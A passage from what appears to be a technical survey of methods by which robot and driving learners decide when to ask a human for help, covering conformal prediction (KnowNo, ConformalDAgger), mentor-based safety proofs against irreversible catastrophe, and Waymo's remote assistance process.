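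Uncertainty signals don't always give an early warning. In one of Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues' tests, on other LIBERO tasks, the fastest method took an average of 47% of the maximum run length to detect a failure. Huang and colleagues got earlier alarms from the robot's actions, by measuring how large they are and how much each new plan contradicts the previous one. Their detector could raise an alarm before an observer could see the failure, while *SAFE* reacted only once the robot had failed.

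### What has reached driving

The tests of Diff-DAgger and Reward-DAgger described here all involve manipulation. Driving researchers have also used generative planners, but mostly without asking a person for help. Because the route is fixed in Wintel and colleagues' simulator, most of the expert's valid alternatives differ in speed, so they based their braking rule on the spread of speeds. The car may therefore brake simply because waiting and going are both reasonable. This false alarm does little harm in traffic, but it would be more annoying if it interrupted a driver.

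*ExecDiffuser* (2026) uses uncertainty in its forecasts to decide when a car needs a fallback manoeuvre. It detected 87.6% of the situations that required one. Its rate of wrongly accepting a plan as valid was 2.7% overall, but 5.1% at junctions with a blocked view. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) gradually transfers control in the opposite direction, from a human driver to a diffusion model.

The closest driving work to Reward-DAgger is Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, which trains a vision-language-action model in the CARLA simulator. A scripted expert takes over for 2.5 seconds in any of three situations:

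- The car has failed to slow down for half a second when the expert would have braked.
- A collision is less than a second away at the current speed.
- The car is stuck in heavy traffic.

The last rule resembles Reward-DAgger's test for a stall, while the other two react to immediate danger. The model also trains on the second before each takeover, with a written warning about the coming hazard as the label, so it learns to react earlier. Its driving score rose to 89.7, about 5 points above the starting model's, and the average time to a possible collision increased by 12%. The rules rely on exact information about the road from the simulator and on an expert who is always watching and can take over immediately.

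## KnowNo and ConformalDAgger: setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

Every rule for requesting help needs a threshold. HG-DAgger sets it by averaging the doubt at past takeovers, and ThriftyDAgger derives it from a query budget. Neither method limits how often the learner makes a mistake without asking. Conformal prediction takes the error rate that the user will accept and computes the threshold from examples with known answers.

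### From an error rate to a threshold

Conformal prediction works with any model that assigns a confidence to each possible answer. It returns a set of answers instead of a single one.

1. The engineer collects n calibration examples, which are situations with known correct answers that the model did not train on.
2. The computer scores each example as 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct answer.
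3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one ranked ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ as the threshold. Here ε is the accepted error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In a new situation, it scores every possible answer in the same way and keeps those whose score does not exceed the threshold.

With n = 99 and ε = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, every option with a confidence of at least 0.2 stays. Suppose a robot has four options with confidences of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The first two stay, and the robot asks for help because more than one option remains.

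The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the new case and the 99 calibration cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's correct answer is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so the answer has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90 and staying in the set. This holds even if the model's confidences are inaccurate. A poor model produces high scores on the calibration cases, which raises the threshold and keeps more options.

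The 90% is an average over situations. If 90 of 100 instructions are clear and 10 are ambiguous, a robot that handles all the clear ones correctly and all the ambiguous ones wrongly still meets it. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, about one set in a hundred is so unrepresentative that the true rate is 82% or lower.

### KnowNo: planning as a multiple-choice question

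*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to robots that use a large language model to turn instructions into actions. For example, a person might tell its system, KnowNo, to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

1. The language model proposes four different next steps, labelled A to D. The computer adds option E, "an option not listed here".
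2. The language model has to pick the correct letter, and the computer reads off the probability it gives to each one.
3. The conformal threshold removes the unlikely options.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the remaining options, or supplies the right step if it was not listed.

KnowNo uses letters because a language model tends to give long sentences a lower probability than short ones, whatever they mean. Comparing the probabilities of single letters avoids this bias.

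If the person always answers correctly, the robot picks a wrong step only when the correct option is missing from the set. Limiting how often that happens therefore limits planning errors. Ren and colleagues also wanted the limit to hold with 99% certainty for the particular calibration set they had collected. With their 400 examples, an 85% guarantee at that certainty means calibrating for about 89%. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks.

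If the model's confidences are true probabilities, conformal prediction also gives the smallest sets on average. This does not guarantee the fewest questions, because the robot asks whenever a set contains more than one option. Two sets of two options lead to two questions, while a set of one and a set of three lead to only one question, although the average size is the same. Ren and colleagues leave minimising the number of questions to future work.

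### Tasks with several steps

A robot that clears a table makes many decisions, so a 90% guarantee for each one would be weak for the whole task. Over five steps, the chance that every set contains the correct option could be as low as 50%. The steps are also not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next.

KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. A task's score is 1 minus the lowest confidence the model gave any correct step. If the correct steps had confidences of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.90, the task's score is 0.75. KnowNo ranks these scores as before and applies the resulting threshold at every step. With a threshold of 0.8, the correct step stays in the set throughout this task, because even the lowest confidence is above 0.2.

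The calibration examples include only situations that follow correct actions, so they may not cover those a robot reaches after a mistake. The guarantee still holds, because a task with a mistake already counts as a failure. However, the robot asks more questions, since a single low-confidence step is enough to give a whole task a high score. Labelling the 400 examples also took about four hours instead of one and a half.

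### KnowNo's results

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions with a vague description, number or position, such as "a few blocks". KnowNo came closest overall to the target success rate of 85%. The main alternative, Simple Set, adds options from the most to the least likely until their confidences sum to the target. At some success rates, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set, and the reduction was largest on the most ambiguous instructions.

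An ensemble made by prompting the language model 20 times with different examples also did well at moderate targets. But it needed 20 times the computation, and sometimes none of the 20 answers was correct. The right option then had a confidence of zero, so asking for more help did not raise the success rate further.

Two tests used real robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the language model knew. In the other, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen.

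| Test | Method | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting | No help | 41% | 38% | – |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | – |

Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set to plan as well as KnowNo, so the last column is a fair comparison. KnowNo asked less often, though in the sorting test it still asked at least once in 92% of trials. The guarantee assumes that the robot always carries out a correct plan. In the kitchen it sometimes failed to, so only 76% of the tasks succeeded even though the plans met the 85% target.

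### Questions about clear instructions

On the same kitchen tasks with GPT-3.5 as the planner, KnowNo still chose the right plan 87% of the time, but it asked for help in 86% of tasks instead of 67%. GPT-3.5's scores were poor because they favoured the letters D and E whatever those stood for, so the threshold had to keep more options to maintain the success rate.

Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, measured how many of KnowNo's questions were unnecessary. In 200 household tasks with GPT-4 Turbo, KnowNo's sets contained the intended action 84.5% of the time, close to the 85% target. But KnowNo asked for help in 51.3% of the tasks with a clear instruction, and when it acted without asking, it was wrong 35.3% of the time. This error rate is compatible with the guarantee, which applies to all tasks taken together, not separately to those in which the robot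 acts without asking.

Their own method first retrieves three similar past tasks, each with an explanation of why certain actions were acceptable, and adds them to the prompt. With the same conformal step, the robot then asked for help in only 6.4% of clear tasks, and 21.6% of its unassisted actions were wrong. When the language model listed the acceptable options without the conformal step, and therefore without the guarantee, both figures were lower, at 0% and 3.8%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the language model to produce smaller conformal sets, which also reduces the number of requests.

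*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) provides a harder test, with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions. The instructions in each pair differ by a detail, such as "a mug" and "a ceramic mug". Some of the vague versions call for a question because only the user knows the answer, such as which mug to use, but common sense resolves others, such as whether to wash vegetables before making a salad.

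KnowNo and two other conformal methods did badly. The robot typically either always asked for help or never did, regardless of which version it received. In most comparisons, having the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" gave more accurate results. Ivanova and colleagues reran KnowNo on its original tasks and got results in line with the published ones (79% success with help in 80% of tasks), so they suspect those tasks were too simple. The language models they used, such as GPT-4, are now several generations old, and newer ones may be better at telling the paired versions apart.

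Even a necessary question helps only if the person understands it. Ren and colleagues assume that the person answers correctly, and *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) points out that KnowNo has no method for making its questions easy to answer.

### Ambiguous instructions and missing skills

When a user asks for "the mug" and there are two, the robot may know how to fetch either, so it needs a short answer about which one the user wants rather than more demonstrations. At the cones, the instruction to drive home is clear but the car lacks the skill, so it needs a demonstration or a takeover. A large conformal set does not distinguish between these two cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, credits Liang and colleagues with separating ambiguity from difficulty, but Liang and colleagues warn that their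 method cannot tell different types of uncertainty apart.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a system that does try to separate them. A diffusion policy proposes ten sequences of actions, and a second network predicts what the cameras would show after each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words and then compares them with the instruction. The list of outcomes also includes "none of the above". The conformal set determines what happens next:

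- If it contains a single outcome, the robot carries out the matching actions.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks for a takeover and later trains on the correction.

Suppose the user says "put the block in the hole on my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposals put it in the right-hand hole. A vision-language model that only compares the outcomes with the instruction tends to choose the right-hand hole with too much confidence. Yuan and colleagues make it list the possible intentions first. If it gives a 90% chance that the user is right-handed, "right-hand hole" gets a confidence of 0.9 and "none of the above" gets 0.1. If the confidence threshold is low enough, both options remain and the robot asks the user. If the user turns out to be left-handed, only "none of the above" remains, and the robot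 asks for a takeover.

This score reached the target of 85% with fewer questions than the alternatives. When the model reasoned step by step before giving its confidences, the robot asked in nearly every case. In simulation, the person supplied about 6% of the steps, compared with 20% under HG-DAgger and 27% under EnsembleDAgger. When a real arm inserted blocks, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. The saving over HG-DAgger was therefore small, although HG-DAgger also requires someone to watch throughout. Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of human effort. Their guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what the actions would do, which is doubtful in a place the predicting network has never seen.

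### When the surroundings change

A car calibrated on the ring road has no guarantee at the cones, because the new case is no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a general result to limit the damage:

new limit on the error rate = ε + n/(n + 1) · (2d − d²),

where d measures the difference between the old and new distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With n = 99, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the limit rises from 10% to about 29%. With d = 0.5 it is 84%. The actual error rate may be much lower, but nobody can calculate d in advance for a road they have not seen.

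A different mix of familiar cases can also break the guarantee. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that prediction sets contained the correct answer too rarely when some diagnoses became more common than in the calibration data. A household robot calibrated mostly on clear instructions may fall below its target success rate with a user who often gives vague ones. The remedy in both cases is to recalibrate on examples from the new setting.

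Rahaman and Deshmukh (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, generate those examples artificially. Their planner measures a known quantity such as traffic density, and a diffusion model produces synthetic traffic of that density for calibration. This can work when engineers have foreseen what might change and the car can measure it, so it would cover the cones only if engineers had anticipated roadworks.

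### ConformalDAgger: following an expert who changes

The expert's behavior can also change. Suppose the ring-road driver starts leaving more room when passing parked cars. The road is familiar, so the five networks still agree and their estimated uncertainty stays low, even though they all now steer differently from the driver. The system can detect the change only from new actions by the driver.

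ConformalDAgger, introduced by Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, uses these actions to adjust its uncertainty during the drive. It puts an interval around the learner's action a, from a − q_low to a + q_high, which should contain the expert's action. After every time step it updates each margin q by the rule

new q = q + (γ/p)(err − α) · obs.

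Here obs is 1 if the expert gave an action and 0 otherwise, and err is 1 if that action fell outside the interval on that side. The accepted share of misses is α, the step size is γ, and p is the probability of receiving an expert action at that moment. Dividing by p makes up for the missing labels, so if the expert acts only one time in five, each action counts five times as much.

If α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and p = 0.2, then γ/p is 0.05. The learner steers 0.11 with a margin of 0.05 on each side, so the interval runs from 0.06 to 0.16. The driver takes over and steers 0.20, which is above the interval. The upper margin grows by 0.05 × 0.9 to 0.095, and the lower one shrinks by 0.05 × 0.1 to 0.045. The interval widens from 0.10 to 0.14, so if the learner asks for help whenever the width exceeds 0.12, it asks at the next step. A miss widens a margin nine times as much as a hit narrows it, so the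 margin settles where about one expert action in ten falls outside.

The long-run share of misses approaches α without any assumption of exchangeability, even if the expert keeps changing. With a constant step size, the gap after T steps is at most

(B/γ + 1/p) / T,

where B is the largest possible error. For steering between −1 and 1, B is 2, and the bound in this example is 205/T. After 10,000 steps, the gap is at most about 0.02. After 100 steps the bound is about 2, which is useless because a share cannot exceed 1. A larger γ tightens the bound but makes the interval jump more. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots run for a limited time, and their method also resets the margins at the start of each run.

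The proof also assumes that, in a given situation, the expert is as likely to act when the learner is right as when it is wrong. People mostly take over when something looks wrong, so the steps where they act would include too many misses and make the interval too wide.

### A moved cup and a zigzag

In the main simulation, an arm carried a cup to a goal, and the scripted expert changed the goal partway through 15 training episodes. The expert also gave an action without being asked at a random 20% of steps. Before the change, the expert acted in about 20% of steps under ConformalDAgger. In the episode with the change, this rose to about 60%, compared with about 30% for EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's learner then adapted faster to the new goal. LazyDAgger used even more expert actions. All the methods kept only the latest 300 examples, so the expert's actions for the old goal gradually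 dropped out of the training data.

When Zhao and colleagues changed the arm's starting position instead of the expert's goal, ConformalDAgger did about as well as EnsembleDAgger. The width of ConformalDAgger's interval depends on recent errors, not on what the camera shows. A car using it would therefore reach the cones with the same interval it had on the road before them, and the interval would widen only after the driver had corrected the car at least once.

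In a second test, a real robot arm learned from 50 demonstrations to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, and the human expert then switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger asked for much more help after the switch, while EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger asked for only slightly more. After retraining, ConformalDAgger's policy made the clearest zigzag, though the researchers judged this by eye. The test also used a weak version of EnsembleDAgger, which took three samples from one diffusion policy instead of training several networks.

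The guarantee covers the interval, but an engineer still has to choose the width at which the learner asks for help. Zhao and colleagues set this width by hand so that the robot asked few questions before the expert changed. In the simulation, halving it made the robot ask 70% to 80% of the time even in the first episode. Tripling it meant the robot might not detect the change and would have to rely on corrections it hadn't requested. The method worked well across settings between these extremes.

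### A conformal threshold for unfamiliar states

Firouzkouhi and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the states the learner visits instead of its actions. They score each state by its distance to the fifth-nearest state that the expert has labelled. They let the first learner drive, score the states it visits and set the threshold so that a chosen share α of the scores lies above it. After each later run, the expert labels only the states that score above the threshold, so no one has to take over in real time.

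They admit that exchangeability does not hold here, because successive states resemble one another and the learner changes as it trains. The actual query rate was far from the chosen share. On the double pendulum they set α to 0.93, which would mean asking about 93% of the first learner's states. Over all of training, the method used 3.4% as many labels as DAgger, compared with 9.8% for ThriftyDAgger. The threshold stays fixed while the labelled states accumulate, so fewer and fewer states count as unfamiliar. Recalibrating regularly removed most of this decline.

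On a hopping robot, the method needed 37% as many labels as DAgger, while ThriftyDAgger needed 28%. The robot often fell over even under the expert's control, so a familiar state was not necessarily safe. The state of each of the three test robots also consisted of at most 23 measured quantities. To use the method with a camera, an engineer would first have to find a measure of distance that puts similar road scenes close together and the cones far away.

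## Proofs about asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

A conformal threshold allows a robot to make mistakes on a fixed share of tasks, such as one in ten. That is acceptable when a mistake means fetching the wrong bowl, but not when it means a fatal crash. Some researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which a learner can start with no experience, ask the expert less and less often, and still cause a disaster hardly more often than the expert would. Most of them call the expert a mentor.

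### Guarantees that permit a crash

Learning theorists usually measure a learner by its regret, which is its total shortfall against a reference policy over T steps. The standard goal is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per step approaches zero. A regret of √T meets this goal, since it is 100 over 10,000 steps (1% per step) and 1,000 over a million steps (0.1% per step). This is a good result if each mistake wastes a few seconds, but a low average is not enough if a single mistake can kill someone.

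Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most algorithms with such guarantees essentially try every behaviour and see what works. This is safe only where every mistake can be undone, for example because the environment resets after each attempt. DAgger's bound is likewise useful only if the expert can soon recover from a wrong action. Without resets or outside help, a learner can find out whether an untried action is excellent or fatal only by trying it.

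Plaut and colleagues therefore measure survival. Let μₜ be the chance of getting through step t without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through the whole drive is the product μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T. If each step has a survival chance of 0.99999, the product is about 90% after 10,000 steps and 37% after 100,000. They define

regret = log(product for the expert's actions) − log(product for the learner's actions).

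If the expert's actions give a 99% chance of survival and the learner's give 95%, the regret is about 0.04. The goal is for this total, not just its average per step, to approach zero as T grows. T is the planned length of the drive, so the learner can offset the extra chances to crash on a longer drive by following a stricter rule from the start. The share of steps on which the learner asks for help must also approach zero. The learner never observes the chances μₜ, and gets no information except the expert's action when it asks.

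### Similar situations

To act without asking, the learner has to apply old answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. Write m(x) for the expert's action in situation x. For any other situation x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′).

The left side is the change in the chance of survival if the learner, in situation x, copies what the expert does in x′. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.02, copying changes that chance by at most 0.01. In the paper's example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. The assumption still allows the expert to steer differently in two neighbouring situations, as long as the two actions would be almost equally safe in each.

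Whether local generalisation holds depends on how situations are encoded as numbers. Two camera images may differ only in the few pixels that show whether a light is red or green. A distance based on pixels would treat them as nearly the same, but a suitable encoding must put them far apart. The learner does not need to know this encoding or the value of L, but it must be able to measure reliably how far the present situation is from the nearest relevant one on record. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalisation, no algorithm can guarantee safety with few queries, even when the expert's policy is easy to learn.

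### Why similarity is not enough

Their impossibility result shows that local generalisation is not enough either. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, the range is split into many equal sections, and there are two actions. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges. A coin flip determines which action is safe in each section, so the mentor's answer in one section doesn't help the learner choose in another.

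In a drive of a million steps with 1,000 queries, L = 1 and about 31,600 sections, at least 97% of the sections never receive a query. There the learner can only guess, and it is wrong about half the time. Each wrong action has an average risk of about 1 in 126,000, but half a million of them give a regret of about 4, which means a 2% chance of survival. The expert knows the safe action everywhere and is certain to survive.

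The number of sections in the proof depends on the number of queries. With more sections, each mistake is less dangerous, but the queries cover a smaller share of them. As long as the share of steps with a query approaches zero, some intermediate number of sections makes the regret grow without limit. In the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is therefore almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even with a perfect expert.

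### When both regret and queries can shrink

The construction works because the expert's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of rules of the form "brake if the gap to the car ahead is below a certain distance" has a VC dimension of 1, because some of these rules require braking at 20 metres and others do not, but none requires braking at 20 metres and not at 10.

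A finite VC dimension is enough if no small region of possible situations comes up far more often than its size would suggest. If the class also has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement, the situations can arise in any way, even if an opponent picks them.

For two possible actions, the algorithm does the following at each step:

1. It keeps a pool of candidate policies with weights, draws one according to its weight and notes the action it proposes.
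2. With a small probability it asks the expert anyway, and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. It finds the nearest stored situation in which the expert chose the proposed action. If this is further away than a set distance r, it asks the expert and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it carries out the proposed action.

Suppose the drawn policy proposes following the old white line at the cones, and the nearest stored situation in which the expert followed a line is 0.3 away. This distance exceeds r = 0.1, so the car asks. It asks even if the expert has already crossed the line at some very similar cones, because that answer supports a different action. Firouzkouhi and colleagues' rule measures the distance to any labelled state, so it would treat the place as familiar in that case.

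The safety proof multiplies two limits. Known results about weighted pools of policies limit the number of steps on which the proposal differs from the expert's action. Local generalisation limits the damage from each, because the learner acts alone only within r of a situation in which the expert did the same thing:

added risk ≤ number of mistakes × L × r.

With 20 mistakes, L = 0.5 and r = 0.01, the added risk is at most 0.1. If r is made smaller for longer drives, the total added risk moves towards zero.

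A smaller r also makes more situations count as unfamiliar, so the proof must also bound the number of queries. Only a limited number of stored situations can fit into the space if they are all more than r apart. A new entry can be closer to an older one only when the pool's proposal was wrong. For example, the pool may propose going left, the expert may answer "right", and the new entry may lie next to an older "right". The proof has already bounded how often the proposal is wrong.

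If n numbers describe a situation, the regret falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). For n = 1, these are T^(−1/3) and T^(5/6). The share of steps with a query then falls as T^(−1/6), so it halves when the drive is 64 times as long.

### Reward as well as survival

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still do badly, for example by driving into a car park with no way out. The regret above compares the learner's action with the expert's in the situations the learner reaches, and in the car park the expert could do no better. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the learner's total reward with the expert's when each follows its own path from the same start. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low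 reward forever. By this measure, a learner that picks the wrong action has a regret of T − 1, the largest possible after the first step.

The algorithm is close to the earlier one, and the new step is a proof that avoiding catastrophe in general also secures reward:

shortfall in reward ≤ (T + 1) × catastrophe regret.

Here the catastrophe regret is the sum of the added risks rather than the difference in logarithms. The assumption about similar situations is now that copying the expert's action from a nearby situation only slightly changes the probabilities of the next situation. The proof treats this change as the risk of a catastrophe. In the worst case, a learner that leaves the expert's path loses 1 unit of reward at every remaining step, as in the analysis of cloning. If the changes over 10,000 steps add up to 0.001, the shortfall is at most about 10 units out of 10,000.

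For this measure, the average shortfall approaches zero, but the total may keep growing. This result still goes further than the two previous guarantees of this kind for learners with outside help, which assumed a finite number of possible situations, so that a learner could eventually ask about every one. A learner that relies on a camera may not be able to do this, because it might never receive exactly the same image twice.

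But queries decline very slowly when situations are complex. In the new bound, the share of steps with a query is proportional to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the length of the drive and n is how many numbers describe the situation. Halving this share requires a drive 16 times as long if n is 1, about 4 million times as long if n is 10, and about 6 × 10⁶⁰ times as long if n is 100. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from recorded data, so that the learner does not have to explore the whole space of situations through queries.

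### Using the lowest plausible probability

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the learner uses a finite or countable set of models of the expert rather than distances between situations. Each model gives a probability for every action after any history of events. The learner starts with a prior weight for each model and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only actions that the expert chose.

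The learner then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01 and α = 0.1, it keeps only the first two. The third falls short because it would need a weight of at least 0.1 × (0.6 + 0.3 + 0.09) = 0.099. With a smaller α, the learner keeps more models and is more cautious.

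For each action, the learner takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the learner asks for help with the remaining probability.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.7 | 0.9 | Goes left with probability 0.7 |
| Right | 0.3 | 0.1 | Goes right with probability 0.1 |
| | | | Asks with probability 0.2 |

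AdaRIP's worst-case planner also uses the lowest score from any model, but to choose a plan. Here the shortfall determines how often the learner asks. If both models gave 0.5 to each side, the learner would never ask, however unpredictable the expert is. The rule therefore avoids the false alarms that plain variance causes at an obstacle with two good routes.

It also limits what the learner can do wrong. Suppose model 2 is correct, so the expert goes right with probability 0.1. The learner goes right on its own with probability 0.1. It asks with probability 0.2, and the expert then goes right a tenth of the time, which adds 0.02. The total of 0.12 is 1.2 times the expert's own probability. In general, as long as the true model is among those the learner keeps, the probability of any action is at most the expert's probability multiplied by 1 plus the chance of asking. An action that the expert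 would never take therefore has probability zero.

These factors multiply from step to step. If the chance of asking stayed at 0.2 for 100 steps, a bad event could become about 80 million times as likely as under the expert. The limit on unlikely events is therefore useful only if queries become rarer over time.

### Bounds on queries and unlikely events

Cohen and colleagues prove that they do. Let A be the number of actions and w the prior weight of the true model. Then

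expected sum of (chance of asking)³ over all steps ≤ (A/α³) × (24/w + 12).

If the learner kept asking with probability 0.1 forever, the sum would grow by 0.001 at every step and eventually pass any limit. So the learner can keep asking indefinitely, but its queries must become rare. With probability at least 1 − α/w, the learner never drops the true model from the set it keeps.

In a toy example, the expert recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. The learner had about half a million models and set α to 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, or for about 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. This is far below the theorem's limit on queries, which is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weights, but the true expert was one of the learner's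 models.

The paper's main result is that if an event such as a crash is unlikely enough when the expert acts throughout, it is also unlikely when the learner acts and asks for help. However, the upper limit on the event's probability under the learner falls very slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube of the logarithm of its probability under the expert. With two actions, α = 0.01, w = 0.1 and a drive of 100 steps, the limit is below 1 only for events that the expert would cause with a probability below about 10⁻⁷⁴⁰⁰, so the result gives no useful limit for the crashes that human drivers occasionally have.

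The limit on queries also applies only to runs in which the learner keeps the true model, and with these values it may discard that model in up to 10% of runs. Setting α to 0.001 reduces this maximum to 1% but makes the limit on queries 1,000 times as large.

Better bounds may be possible, but not for every set of models. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that introduced the paper, described a learner with N models, only one of them right, that faces N decisions. At one decision, which the learner cannot identify in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. At every decision, then, one model disagrees with all the others and may be the right one, so the only safe choice is to ask. Most of the answers eliminate only one model, so half a million models could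 require half a million queries. If each answer eliminated half of the models, about 19 queries would be enough. One of the paper's authors replied that the example was unrealistic and that early observations would usually eliminate a large share of the wrong models.

### What driving does to the premises

Both proofs assume that the true expert is among the learner's models. No driver matches a computer model exactly, and Cohen and colleagues call this a main weakness of their results. They suggest that a learner might still be safe if the closest model rarely causes bad events, but do not prove it. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. That excludes a driver who wanders within the lane or starts leaving more room beside parked cars. Cohen and colleagues allow random choices and changing habits if one of the models describes them.

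The guarantees also depend on the quality of the expert, since they compare the learner with the expert and not with a perfect driver. Plaut and colleagues argue that a high-stakes system should have an expert who is almost always safe, and that if there is none, perhaps nobody should build the system. An attentive driver may meet this standard on an ordinary road, but a driver who has just looked up from a phone may not, and the proofs do not distinguish between the two.

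The proofs assume that the expert can answer at any step before the situation changes, which is clearly not true in driving. They include the number of queries but not the time the driver needs to switch attention. If a car made 20 decisions a second and had a 0.2 chance of asking at each, Cohen and colleagues' rule would query the driver four times a second on average. Their result on unlikely events also requires that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it, so it would not cover a delay that occurs only when the driver has to take over.

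Plaut and colleagues' results on reward assume that the learner observes everything relevant about its situation. A learned driver may not, for example when a parked lorry hides a pedestrian from the camera. Cohen and colleagues avoid this assumption by letting the models use the whole history of observations.

Computation is a further obstacle. Plaut and colleagues' first algorithm may need up to (41/ε)^d candidate policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the precision with which the pool covers the class. With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the car would have to process about 10³⁶ policies at every step. The lowest-probability rule was inspired by Cohen and Hutter's earlier learner in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), which evaluates plans under pessimistic models of the world and defers to a mentor. That learner is also proven to eventually do at least about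 as well as the mentor and to ask ever more rarely, but an exact version is intractable. The rule for imitation is computable if every model is a program that runs fast enough, but it is still far from practical for a car.

Plaut and colleagues' proofs also require the learner to recognise unfamiliar situations without error. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, including Plaut, showed how difficult this is in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Their experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to reach a coin. The learner was trained by reinforcement learning on levels where the coin was always at the far right, so it learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and a policy trained on the new levels served as the expert.

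Asking for help when it was unsure which action to take improved the learner's performance, but it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked better, especially when the detector used the learner's internal features. But this worked only about as well as asking at random moments, which sometimes came before the mistake.

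Trinh and colleagues then trained two request rules directly on the test levels, which a real car could not do for situations it has yet to meet. The rule that used the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it was absent. The rule that used the learner's features asked more often without the coin (13.4%) than with it (6.1%), and mostly near ledges. They concluded that the features probably did not represent the coin, since it had never mattered during training. Similarly, if a car's features left out the cones, it would measure almost no distance between the roadworks and the ordinary road, and Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would not ask for help.

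*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced YRC-Bench, a benchmark for testing such request rules in a wider range of environments. The proofs let the learner interact with the expert during training, but YRC-Bench does not, and at test time the learner has to handle both a changed environment and an unfamiliar expert.

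## Waymo's robotaxis: requests for help in commercial service

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody in the driver's seat. The driving software can send questions to a person in an office, who has not been watching the drive and may be on another continent. An answer takes seconds on an ordinary day, but late answers added to traffic jams during a power cut in December 2025. The proofs about mentors, by contrast, assume that answers always arrive in time.

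### How a car asks

Waymo described the process in a letter of February 2026, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published along with replies from other companies. A request goes through these steps:

1. The software meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help. It may send a request even if it could confidently carry on without an answer.
2. The request goes to a free helper whom Waymo has certified for that type of question.
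3. The software stays in control of the car and keeps working on the question. Most of the time it finds an answer before the helper does.
4. Otherwise the helper sends a piece of information or advice. The tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle.
5. The software accepts the advice, delays acting on it or rejects it.
6. The helper returns to a pool and waits for the next request, usually from a different car.

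In one of Waymo's examples, a helper suggested a path just as a cyclist was about to cross it, and the car waited until the road was clear.

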